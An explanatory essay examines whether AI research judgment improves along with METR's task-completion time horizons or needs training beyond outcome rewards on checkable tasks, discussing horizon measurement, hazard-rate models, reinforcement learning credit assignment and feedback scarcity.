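# Is research judgment a separate skill, or part of being able to do long tasks?

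## What is being measured, and what is in dispute?

Research judgment, which many researchers call research taste, is the ability to make good open-ended research decisions before anyone knows how they will turn out. AI systems are completing steadily longer technical tasks, and people who follow this trend disagree about whether research judgment will develop as part of it or needs training that longer tasks do not provide.

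Suppose a laboratory asks an AI agent (a language model that can run programs and use other tools by itself) to speed up a training script, the program that turns data into a new model. The agent times the script, changes something, times it again and keeps the changes that helped. Within minutes it has a measurement for every attempt. A researcher at the same laboratory, with three months and a fixed share of the computers, has to decide whether faster training is worth working on at all. Better data might matter more, and so might a different model design, which would soon make the faster script useless. The researcher may find out in a year whether the choice was good, but will probably never find out what the rejected projects would have achieved.

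OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) places the company's own systems on the agent's side of that contrast. OpenAI reports having an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

Research judgment covers at least two kinds of decision. Problem selection means deciding which question, project or experiment is worth pursuing. An abandonment decision means stopping an approach and putting the remaining time and compute elsewhere. The agent with the script faces an abandonment decision when, after five hours of rewriting how the script loads its data with almost no gain, it must choose whether to continue or work on the arithmetic instead. It faces much less problem selection, because whoever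 wrote the instruction had already done most of it.

Speeding up the script is also a checkable task, meaning that someone can score the result quickly and reliably, usually with a program. Choosing the laboratory's next project is a judgment-heavy task, meaning that experts have to assess the result, or its worth becomes clear only much later.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The evidence that AI systems complete longer tasks comes mainly from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the working time a skilled human needs to complete the task.

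They began with 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a person seconds. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster without breaking it, which is similar to the job of the agent with the training script.

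METR then timed skilled professionals, who had about five years of relevant experience on average, as they did the tasks. It collected more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. For each task, it took the geometric mean of the times from only the successful attempts, because this kind of average is less affected by very slow times. Where METR had no usable human time, its researchers estimated one. The models attempted each task about eight times. A program scored each attempt, and METR then counted it as a pass or a failure.

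The last step is to fit a curve to each model's passes and failures:

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes people t hours. The fit finds the values of h and β that make the model's actual record most probable. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how fast p falls as tasks get longer.

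For a model with h = 16 hours and β = 0.6, a 4-hour task is two doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, so the expression inside σ is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the predicted success rate is about 77%. A 64-hour task is two doublings longer, which gives −1.2 and about 23%. For a success rate of 80%, the expression must equal about 1.39. The task must therefore be 1.39 / 0.6 ≈ 2.31 doublings shorter than 16 hours, which puts the 80% horizon near 3.2 hours. This model can do two days' work half the time, but it succeeds four times in five only on tasks that take a morning or less. Kwa and colleagues found a gap of this size in their data, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

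METR's time horizon measures how difficult a task is, with human time as the unit. A 16-hour horizon does not mean that the agent can run unattended for 16 hours, as METR explains in the questions and answers on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its current figures. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR also treats a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

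A task's length explains only part of its difficulty for an AI agent. METR reports that an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5, which then had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third.

### The trend

When Kwa and colleagues first reported the measure in March 2025, the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks that still have checkable answers.

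Much of that acceleration had appeared earlier. The seven-month doubling time is an average since 2019. When METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, the average over the whole period barely changed, but the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. These estimates also depend on the choice of tasks, as the older suite had given 165 and 109 days for the same periods.

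The speed of the trend is more certain than any single model's horizon. Models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so a batch of unusually easy long tasks raises every horizon together and barely changes the slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for error in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

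METR counts a working month as 167 hours. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes 2.6 doublings, or about nine and a half months at the November pace, so the horizon would reach one month in September 2027. Kwa and colleagues, extrapolating from the slower trend, had expected this between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

### What the measure leaves out

METR has published a good deal about the weaknesses of its time horizon estimates. *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026), a January post by one of the original paper's main authors, collects many of them, including imprecision. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Estimates for later models were even less precise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and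 explains that METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. In the January 2026 task suite, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. By May, it was warning readers not to rely on any figure above 16 hours from that suite.

The fitted curve also adds some uncertainty. In a March analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. This improved the model's record, but its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper. METR judged that the selection of tasks matters more than modelling choices, often moving a horizon by a factor of two in either direction.

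Increasing human time by the same factor can also add different amounts of difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard METR's tasks are for models directly from the models' results and compared that difficulty with human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and climbs steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A projection that counts doublings treats these two increases as equal.

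The kinds of tasks METR can include matter most for research judgment. They are self-contained and well specified, they need little background knowledge of a particular project, and a program can grade them. As the January post points out, anything a program can grade can also be used for reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which a model makes many attempts and the better-scoring ones become more likely. METR therefore tests models on the kind of work developers train them on most heavily, and it says that it is hard to build gradable tasks that do not overstate the models' abilities. Kwa and colleagues did find that models do worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, for instance those with limited resources or a changing environment. But performance on the messier tasks improved at a similar rate, which gives some support for applying the trend more broadly.

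Time horizons measured on one kind of task may not hold for other work. METR reports that horizons on visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons derived from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI released on its staff's real tasks. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-derived horizons were 33 times longer than the ones OpenAI observed. Naam's figures depend on converting a general index of model ability into METR-style hours, so the exact ratio is not very reliable, but the conversion alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

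METR is also wary of extending the measure to months. Most month-long work involves other people, but no task in the January suite includes interaction with a human. METR could not say whether a model with a three-year horizon would need a manager's feedback during its work.

The time a task takes humans also may not reflect how hard it is. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the measure's authors, the interviewer, Daniel Filan, observed that people who can solve a simple differential equation need about as long for it as people need to multiply two two-digit numbers by hand, though the equation seems harder. Rein answered that METR means to factor out expertise. What remains may be something like the number of actions a task requires, and so closer to agency, an idea he called hard to pin down. Research decisions can be very short by this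 measure. An experienced scientist may need ten minutes to see that a proposed project is hopeless, after years of watching similar projects fail. A model with a 27-hour horizon on software tasks may or may not be able to make that ten-minute judgment.

### Three ways for judgment to be distinct

People who call research judgment a separate skill can mean that it is made of different abilities. Making a script faster requires reading code, keeping track of many steps and noticing mistakes. Choosing a project requires estimating how likely each candidate is to work, how valuable an answer would be and what resources it would take to get one. Some of those estimates depend on knowledge of the field that no single task contains. But different abilities could still improve together, as children's height and vocabulary do for years.

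They can also mean that judgment varies independently across models. Two models with the same 20-hour horizon would then differ widely in the projects they picked, and the horizon would be a poor guide to either model's judgment. A rising average cannot test this, since newer models beat older ones on nearly everything. It is more useful to compare models with equal horizons, or to compare scores after removing their common rise over time.

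Or they can mean that judgment needs different training. A training signal is the information, during training, about which of a model's outputs were better. An outcome reward is a training signal based only on a task's final result, not on the steps that led to it. If a model is rewarded for making a script run 40% faster, everything it did along the way becomes more likely next time, including the hour it wasted. Transfer is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another kind. Judgment is distinct in this sense if training with outcome rewards on long, checkable tasks transfers to it weakly or not at all.

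One of these claims can be true while another is false. A developer might train its models on long coding tasks and, separately, on experts' ratings of research proposals. Horizon and judgment would then rise together across its models even if neither kind of training improved the other ability, and an outsider who saw only the finished models would take them for one skill. Judgment could also be made up of quite different abilities and still improve without separate training as models learn to do longer tasks, provided those tasks exercise the abilities it needs.

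The dispute is mainly about training. The one-skill view is that research judgment improves as part of the ability to complete long tasks. Its proponents can accept that judgment has components of its own, but they hold that whatever lengthens a model's time horizon also improves its judgment, so models with equal horizons should have roughly equal judgment. The separate-signal view is that research judgment needs training beyond whatever lengthens time horizons, even if the two abilities share a great deal. Its proponents expect judgment to fall behind wherever developers train mainly on checkable work, and to catch up once someone finds a good training signal for it.

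METR's critics are not alone in worrying about the signal. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that reinforcement learning drove the gains in coding and math but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress has sped up but similarly cautioned that tasks whose correctness is harder to verify may not have seen the same acceleration.

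The answer may differ between choosing a problem and deciding when to abandon an approach. An agent that spends nine of its ten hours on a dead end usually fails the task, so an outcome reward carries some information about when to stop. METR's tasks include such decisions. When Kwa and colleagues sorted failed runs by cause, they attributed 12 of 31 failures by an early GPT-4 model to repeating actions that had already failed, and 8 to giving up too soon. For o1, a later OpenAI model, the counts were 2 and 16 out of 32. Both errors therefore occur in work that a program can grade, though the counts do not show that o1 gave up more readily, because its failures were on harder tasks.

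Task results provide much less evidence about problem selection than about abandonment decisions. Every attempt at a task starts from the same problem, so a reward for solving it doesn't measure whether the problem was worth the time. An agent on a long task does choose its own small experiments, and one disagreement between the two sides is whether skill at that transfers to choosing whole projects. A person could consistently hold the one-skill view of abandonment decisions and the separate-signal view of problem selection.

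The answer matters to plans that rely on AI to do alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and says that such a system could also serve as an automated alignment researcher. On the one-skill view, developers can hand over larger parts of alignment research as the time horizon grows, eventually including the choice of questions. On the separate-signal view, the same systems will first speed up work that has a clear score, such as making training faster, and will help with only the parts of alignment research that someone has already turned into checkable tasks. People would still have to choose the questions and notice when a line of safety work had failed, while more capable models arrived faster than before. A long series of well-run experiments on the wrong question looks very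 much like progress, so mistakes of this kind are hard to see from outside.

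## Why might longer tasks already require research judgment?

The argument that research judgment is part of being able to do long tasks begins with METR's rule that a long task must not be a bundle of short ones. For example, METR avoids ten-hour tasks that people could easily break into ten one-hour jobs.

METR's eight-hour task of making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster is an example of the work this rule includes. A manager with eight engineers could not just give each of them an hour of the work. Somebody first has to find out which parts of the program are slow, then decide whether to rewrite the slowest loop, store the prices differently or test several strategies at once. Each choice changes what work remains. For example, storing the prices differently might make the loop fast enough to leave alone, or it might break code elsewhere in the program. Once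 someone has made these decisions, eight people could probably share the remaining work. The work that is hard to divide is largely choosing a design, an order of work and how much effort to put into each piece.

Those choices resemble small research decisions. The agent has to make them in limited time, before it knows how they will turn out, and a bad one can waste most of the day. A model that chooses badly will fail long tasks even if it writes every function correctly. If this argument is right, a model must be fairly good at such choices to reach a 27-hour horizon, so the time horizon already measures judgment.

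However, the argument has a gap, because a task can also be hard to split when each step needs the result of the one before. Tracing a fault through a long chain of programs might take one person two days, with no way to share the work, even though the next place to look may be obvious at every step. Or a specialist may have to do the whole job alone because explaining the background to anyone else would take longer. METR's rule removes bundles of short tasks, but the long tasks that remain need not involve many real choices.

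### Coding and research taste as one spectrum

Thomas Kwa, one of the main authors of METR's time horizon paper, wrote that coding and research taste might be "two ends of a continuous spectrum from small-scale to large-scale tasks". He was commenting on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), in which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast the automation of AI research and treat the two as different skills. In their model, automating coding lets a project run experiments faster, and automating taste makes it better at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. Kwa included the idea in a list of uncertainties, and said he did not necessarily disagree with the model but needed to think more.

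Kwa went a little further in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which presents his own forecasting model. He treats early research taste as continuous with the planning that coding involves, and ignores late research taste. But simplicity was one of his aims, and his model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model, which uses about six for taste alone. Leaving taste out is therefore weak evidence that it is the same skill as coding. He also does not say where early taste ends.

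Research judgment could plausibly be part of the ability to do long tasks, because small and large decisions require similar thinking. A programmer may choose a data structure in a minute and the layout of a program in an afternoon, and a researcher chooses both this week's experiment and next quarter's project. Each choice requires guessing what will happen, estimating the time and resources needed, and comparing the alternatives. Broader knowledge and better reasoning should help with all of these choices, and it is hard to say at what scale a new ability becomes necessary.

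But even if decisions lie on a continuous spectrum, models may not improve evenly along it. A reply to Kwa's comment describes research taste as a set of rules of thumb that people learn from experience with experiments and that become less useful as the field changes. If that is right, experience matters at least as much as general ability, and a model can get far more experience choosing data structures than choosing research programs. Continuity is good reason to expect improvement on decisions slightly larger than those a model already makes well, but much weaker reason to expect it on decisions a thousand times larger.

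Kokotajlo expects coding skill and research taste to rise together, even though the model separates them. He thinks it's reasonable to guess that taste will be starting to improve significantly by the time autonomous agents speed up coding at least tenfold. With his settings, AI systems match the taste of the median researcher at an AI company at about that point. He trusts this guess more than the model's present method, which ties a level of skill at selecting experiments to a particular time horizon. However, both skills improve in the model as developers add compute and find better training methods, so they would rise together there even if neither helped the other.

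### Why do models fail on long tasks?

A better test of the one-skill view is to ask what stops models from doing longer tasks. If poor judgment stops an agent at 30 hours, an agent that reaches 60 hours probably has better judgment. If something else stops it, the longer horizon is only weak evidence of better judgment. There are at least five plausible explanations for the limit, and several could be true at once.

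Longer tasks may have vaguer goals, which take taste to interpret. A one-minute coding task might be a single ten-line function, which is easy to specify and check. An eight-hour task leaves much of the design open. A month of work usually involves talking to whoever wants the result, or writing code that other people can maintain, and a program cannot easily score either. If models fail long tasks because they lack taste, horizon growth is direct evidence of better judgment. The one-skill view depends on this explanation more than any other, but METR's tasks only partly fit it, because METR specifies their goals closely enough for a program to grade the result. Taste can still affect the method. Even when the final score is clear, an agent that has to improve an experiment over several rounds will get further if it designs the rounds well.

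Models may also fail long tasks because they lack expertise. Many of METR's long tasks are cryptography or machine learning problems that require practical know-how that is hard to get from a web search. If missing expertise is the obstacle, a longer horizon would mainly show that models know more. Knowing more should improve judgment somewhat, since recognizing a hopeless project depends partly on knowing about similar ones. But someone can know how to break a cipher without knowing which ciphers are worth the effort. Models already know a great deal about these fields, so missing expertise is probably not the main reason they fail METR's tasks. It may matter more in jobs that depend on knowledge held inside one company.

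Models may instead fail at longer tasks because of random slips. If every step carries a small chance of a fatal mistake, models will fail more often at tasks with more steps. Horizon growth would then be evidence that models have become more reliable, but almost no evidence about whether they choose well.

A fourth possibility is that models drift away from their training conditions during long tasks. Developers train models on more short tasks than long ones, because short tasks are easier to make and use less compute. In a 16-hour task, an agent may process tens of millions of tokens (word fragments), most of them its own output, which is unlike most of its training data. Early errors can also make later ones more likely, since a language model tends to continue in the manner of the text before it. If drift is the problem, developers can lengthen horizons by training on longer runs or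 managing the agent's memory better. The agent would then decide as well in the last hour as in the first, but its best decisions would be no better than before.

Finally, models may manage time and resources badly. A short function needs little planning, but getting the best score on a machine learning problem in eight hours means dividing time and compute between new ideas and the best one so far. Models often misjudge how long their own work takes and persist with failing approaches. If this is what limits them, a longer horizon is good evidence that they have become better at deciding when to abandon an approach. It is weaker evidence about how well they choose problems, although dividing a budget among possible experiments involves a little of that skill.

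METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an earlier version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues, attributes the early growth to better logical reasoning, better tool use, and "greater reliability and self-awareness in task execution". Greater reliability fits the explanation based on random slips. Self-awareness during a task is closer to managing time and noticing failure, which would count as judgment under the one-skill view.

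### The constant-hazard model

The explanation from random slips can be modeled by assuming that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with minutes measured in human working time. Statisticians call this rate of failure the hazard. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that this assumption, with a single number for each AI model, fits METR's results about as well as METR's two-parameter curve.

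Let S(t) be the chance that the agent completes a task of length t. To complete a task of length a + b, it must get through the first part and then the second. If the hazard never changes, the second part is as risky as a fresh task of length b, so S(a + b) = S(a) × S(b). The chance of success therefore falls by the same factor with each additional hour. If H is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, a task of length 2H has a success rate of one quarter, a task of length 3H has one eighth, and in general

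S(t) = 2^(−t/H)

H is the agent's half-life, and it is also METR's 50% time horizon. To find the 80% horizon, set S(t) to 0.8 and take logarithms to base 2:

−t/H = log₂ 0.8 ≈ −0.322, so t ≈ 0.32H

An agent with a 16-hour half-life would have an 80% horizon of about 5.2 hours. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the formula gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considers within the margin of error.

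The model also explains why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both days'. *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a 2025 talk by Cozmin Ududec of the UK's AI Security Institute, presents a puzzle that the model can account for. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at almost the same rate, although one might expect the more reliable level of performance to be harder to improve. With a constant hazard, halving the failure rate doubles every horizon, so the two grow at the same rate.

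The whole trend toward longer tasks could, in principle, come from models making fewer mistakes per hour, without getting better at choosing an approach. This possibility weakens the case that research judgment is part of being able to do long tasks.

### Does the failure rate stay constant?

Ord has since given up the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a post from February 2026, credits a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution. This adds a second number, k, that lets the hazard change:

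S(t) = 2^(−(t/H)^k)

When k equals 1, this is the constant-hazard model. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k significantly below 1 for every model, with values mostly around 0.6. At that value, the failure rate drops by about a quarter each time the elapsed length doubles. For people, k was about 0.37. The formula gives these success rates for agents and people with the same 50% horizon:

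| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | AI agents (k ≈ 0.6) | People (k ≈ 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H/4 | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| H | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4H | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 16H | under 0.01% | 3% | 14% |

A falling failure rate would make sense if the opening decisions matter most. An agent that has understood the problem and picked a workable approach has got through the part where it was most likely to fail, and the rest is easier. This reading fits the one-skill view, but the data do not show it directly. METR records only whether an agent passed or failed each whole task, and the Weibull curve comes from comparing tasks of different lengths, so it does not show when during a run the agent went wrong.

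Ord had already pointed out another way to get the same curve. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and ten hours on the rest, with a constant hazard in each group. It would pass 72% of one-hour tasks and 29% of eight-hour tasks. A single constant hazard calculated from the one-hour result would give only 7% at eight hours. The hazard seems to fall only because the long tasks the agent passes come almost entirely from the easier group.

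Tasks seem to differ in this way, since GPT-5 always passed about a third of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours and always failed another third. If its risk of failure per minute were constant and the same on every task, its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would imply a pass rate between 40% and 63% on each of these tasks. If it made eight attempts at each task, it would then pass all eight only about 3% of the time, even on the shortest. Random slips that are equally likely on every task therefore cannot be the main explanation. Something about particular tasks makes the agent succeed or fail consistently. The agent could lack knowledge that a task requires, or it could take the wrong approach every time, and a list of passes and failures is not enough to tell which.

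Ududec's analysis has a similar limit. It treats success as a product, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, where each p is the chance of doing one necessary step well enough, given that the earlier steps went well. A step could be a line of arithmetic or a choice of strategy. Once it allowed for differences between models and between tasks, the analysis accounted for patterns of similarity between models that METR's curve had missed. But results within some groups of tasks were still more alike than the analysis predicted, and Ududec did not know why.

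Agents fail less often per hour as tasks get longer. This also counts against the simplest version of the vague-goals explanation, which predicts that they would fail more often because longer tasks contain a larger share of decisions that models make badly. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could hide such an increase, but METR's longest tasks still may not depend on judgment much more than its shorter ones do.

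Hamilton's results also give weak evidence that horizons grew through greater reliability rather than better strategy. The failure rate fell at every stage of a task, while k stayed roughly the same. People succeed more often than agents on tasks far beyond their respective 50% horizons, perhaps because they are better at noticing mistakes and recovering from them. If agents had gained the same ability as their horizons grew, k would probably have moved toward the human value. The evidence is weak because the human data combine people of different ability, which by itself lowers k, and the estimates for single models are noisy. METR's original curve also fits the data slightly better than the Weibull does.

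A longer horizon probably reflects some improvement in judgment, but how much is unknown. The growth measures reliability to the extent that agents had been failing through slips, and part of what researchers mean by judgment to the extent that they had been choosing a bad approach or staying with one too long. METR's pass rates don't show what share of the failures was of each kind.

### The agent does not choose its goal

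The main objection to the one-skill view is that METR gives the agent its goal, however long the task is. This objection would hold even if every failure came from bad strategy. An agent speeding up the trading program doesn't have to consider whether anyone needs it to be 30 times faster. It can also assume the goal is achievable, because METR picks tasks it believes a skilled person can finish. A researcher choosing a problem can't assume that, and much of the skill is in telling which problems can be solved.

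Defenders can reply that an agent on a long task sets many goals for itself. To speed up the program, it might decide to measure memory use, build a small test version or find out whether a different file format would help. Each of these is a small project that the agent chose over others and may have to drop. The projects grow as horizons grow, so an agent with a one-month horizon would set itself subgoals as large as today's entire benchmark tasks, such as "speed up the training script". A laboratory's projects are also subgoals of building a better model, so the line between choosing a goal and choosing a means depends on which goal one starts from.

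This answer works well for decisions within a project, including most decisions about whether to abandon a line of work and the choice of which experiment to run next. The final score depends on these choices, even if it does not show which ones mattered. The answer is much weaker for the choice of the project itself. A subgoal is good if it helps to reach the larger goal, but someone still has to choose the larger goal, and a score for completing it does not show whether another would have been better. The laboratory with the slow training script might have gained more from better data, and an agent could spend a month choosing every experiment well and make the script ten times faster without finding that out. Kwa's early taste may cover the choice of experiments, but the choice between working on the script and working on the data looks more like the late taste that he leaves out.

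## Why might time horizons grow while judgment lags?

Developers also choose the goals in training. The argument for the separate-signal view starts with how that training works. In reinforcement learning with outcome rewards, a developer gives a model the same problem several times, and a program scores each attempt.

Suppose the agent with the slow training script makes eight attempts, and two of them reach the target speed. A pass earns 1 and a failure 0, so the average reward is 0.25. A common version of the method subtracts the average reward r̄ from each attempt's reward r to get its advantage:

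A = r − r̄

The two passing attempts each have an advantage of 0.75, and the six failing attempts each have −0.25. The training algorithm raises the probability of every token in the passing attempts and lowers it for those in the failing ones. Over thousands of problems, habits that usually lead to success, such as timing a program before changing it, become more common. Nobody needs to name those habits or know how to solve the problems, as long as a program can check the solutions.

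### Why solving a problem doesn't show that it was worth solving

Suppose the laboratory somehow knew that working on the script was worth V, on the same scale as the rewards, and added V to the reward for every attempt. The average would also rise by V:

(r + V) − (r̄ + V) = r − r̄

V cancels out, so the model would learn the same thing from an important problem as from a pointless one. If V multiplied the rewards instead, the model would learn more from valuable problems, but only about how to solve them, because the algorithm changes the probability of text the model wrote, and the model didn't write the problem. A developer could let the model choose among problems and reward it for the value of its choice, but would need a way to measure that value.

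More detailed scores don't remove this difficulty. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, points out that many scientific objectives are matters of degree, such as how fast code runs or how well a material conducts. Scoring how well a model does on them gives it more to learn from, but someone still has to decide that conductivity matters.

In mathematics, AI systems have proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had identified as important long before. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, introducing a guest post by Braverman (2026), *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, describes deciding which mathematics is interesting as a "final stronghold" for human mathematicians. If importance depends partly on what mathematicians want, there may be no fixed answer against which to check a choice of problem, even years later.

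Decisions about when to give up are different because the model makes them during the attempt. If the two passing attempts gave up on data loading early and the six failing ones didn't, training makes giving up on it more likely. This teaches the model when to switch approaches, but not when to drop a problem altogether. With pass/fail rewards, an agent that quits scores the same as one that tries and fails, unless the developer also penalizes compute use.

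A model learns nothing from problems it fails on every attempt, because every advantage is then zero. Developers also have reason to distrust such problems. *K2-Horizon* reports that when agents failed all four attempts at a task, the checker was sometimes wrong, most often because it had the same mistake as the reference solution.

### How much feedback does each kind of decision get?

A ten-minute test that runs continuously gives 52,560 results a year, while a project whose worth becomes clear after three months gives four. AI researcher Chris Olah writes in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) that human researchers also get only a few pieces of feedback on their taste each year, because testing a research idea often takes months.

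Running 1,000 copies in parallel gives about 53 million test results and 4,000 project results, but each project still takes three months. The developer can't use what it learns from projects started in January until April, so it can revise how the model chooses only three times during the year, however many copies it runs.

Four results are also very few for learning how to choose projects. Suppose one way of choosing succeeds 10% of the time and a better way succeeds 15% of the time. Under the usual statistical standards (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), telling them apart takes roughly 700 projects chosen each way. At four projects a year, those 1,400 projects would take 350 years, while 1,400 ten-minute tests would take less than ten days. A laboratory could run all the projects side by side and finish in three months, but it would still have to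 pay for 350 years of work.

Ord makes a related calculation in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). A pass/fail result provides at most one bit of information, and less if success is rare or nearly certain (about 0.47 bits at a 10% success rate). Ord estimates that each token provides about three bits in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. An agent may write a million tokens in a task that takes a person an hour and a half, and learn at most one bit from the result. Ord cites Steve Newman's point that training on month-long projects would be slow because it would yield only one bit per month.

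Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits on what a model can learn, that partial scores could raise them, and that some bits are worth much more than others. The calculation also implies that long tasks provide little feedback even when they are checkable, yet time horizons kept growing quickly after Ord published it. Models presumably learned much of what those tasks require from shorter ones, where results are plentiful. The one-skill view relies on this kind of transfer. Scarce feedback alone is therefore not enough to make judgment lag. The separate-signal view also depends on short, checkable tasks giving models little practice at the decisions that matter in research.

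### Crediting an early choice for a late result

A result that arrives late is also hard to trace to the choice that caused it. Rewarding outcomes also reinforces wasted steps. On short tasks this matters little because, with enough attempts, those steps appear about equally often in passes and failures, so their effects roughly cancel. But a three-month project involves hundreds of decisions after the first one, so a well-chosen project can fail because of a bug, or a poorly chosen one can look successful because it was compared with a weak alternative.

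*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, reports that sparse, hard-to-verify rewards make training on long tasks stall or collapse. It describes several methods developers have built in response, including APPO, which uses a "branching score" to find the steps that deserve credit, and PACT, which adds training on privileged records of runs to make feedback less sparse.

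Such methods should help more with deciding whether to abandon an approach than with choosing a problem, because nobody can rerun a laboratory's year from the same starting point to compare two problems. A developer can save a coding run after five hours, let one copy continue with data loading and another switch to the arithmetic, and compare their scores.

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, generalizes from such differences. According to Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that matter, and problem selection does badly on nearly all of them:

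| Property | Speeding up a script | Abandoning an approach within a task | Choosing a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| People agree on what is good | Yes | Yes, given the final score | Often not |
| Fast to check | Minutes | Hours, at the end of the task | Months or years |
| Many checks at once | Yes | Yes | At great cost |
| Little noise | Mostly | Later steps also affect the score | Luck and execution affect the result |
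| Easy to rank solutions | Yes | Yes, given enough runs | Hard across different topics |

Wei's main historical evidence is that benchmarks are easy to check and AI has solved most of them. But he also notes that benchmarks rarely become popular unless they are easy to check. Their history therefore shows that models improve quickly where checking is easy, but gives much less evidence about how slowly they improve elsewhere.

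### Research taste as a stock that loses value

The reply to Kwa that described taste as rules of thumb belongs to a fuller account of how people acquire it. On this account, taste is a stock, like a factory's machinery. Researchers add to it by observing experiments, either directly or through textbooks and conversations. They lose some of it by forgetting, and more of it as the field moves on to questions where their old rules of thumb no longer work. A simple way to write this is

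next year's stock = (1 − d) × this year's stock + s × E

where E is the number of experiments a researcher observes in a year, s is how much taste each one adds, and d is the share of taste lost each year. If d were 30%, a newcomer who had absorbed every textbook would keep about half of that advantage after two years and a sixth after five. Only new experiments could replace the rest.

In this account, thinking harder is a poor substitute for experience. Suppose a model generates many proposals whose quality follows a bell curve, and it always recognizes the best one. The best of 10 will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Each tenfold increase in proposals helps less than the one before. The model could do better by refining its earlier proposals, but it still wouldn't learn how its ideas turn out.

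This account does not settle the dispute, because AI agents could observe far more experiments than any human team. How much they would gain depends on how much taste they acquire from each experiment and how quickly that taste loses value, and neither is known. It also depends on how far taste generalizes, since ten thousand experiments on training scripts might teach a model a lot about scripts and almost nothing about whether better data would matter more.

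### Has progress followed checkability?

Using data from 2023 onward, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of AI progress it tested: its general capabilities index, METR's time horizon and an index of math benchmarks. Progress on these three was roughly two to three times faster among reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Those models arrived along with heavier use of reinforcement learning. The three measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers.

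The fourth measure, based on a machine learning benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that this may be because WeirdML allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. A program also scores WeirdML, so if this explanation is right, fast progress requires developers to train on similar tasks as well as tasks that can be checked. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. None of the four measures covers judgment-heavy work, which METR has since begun to test, so Epoch AI's analysis cannot show that judgment lagged.

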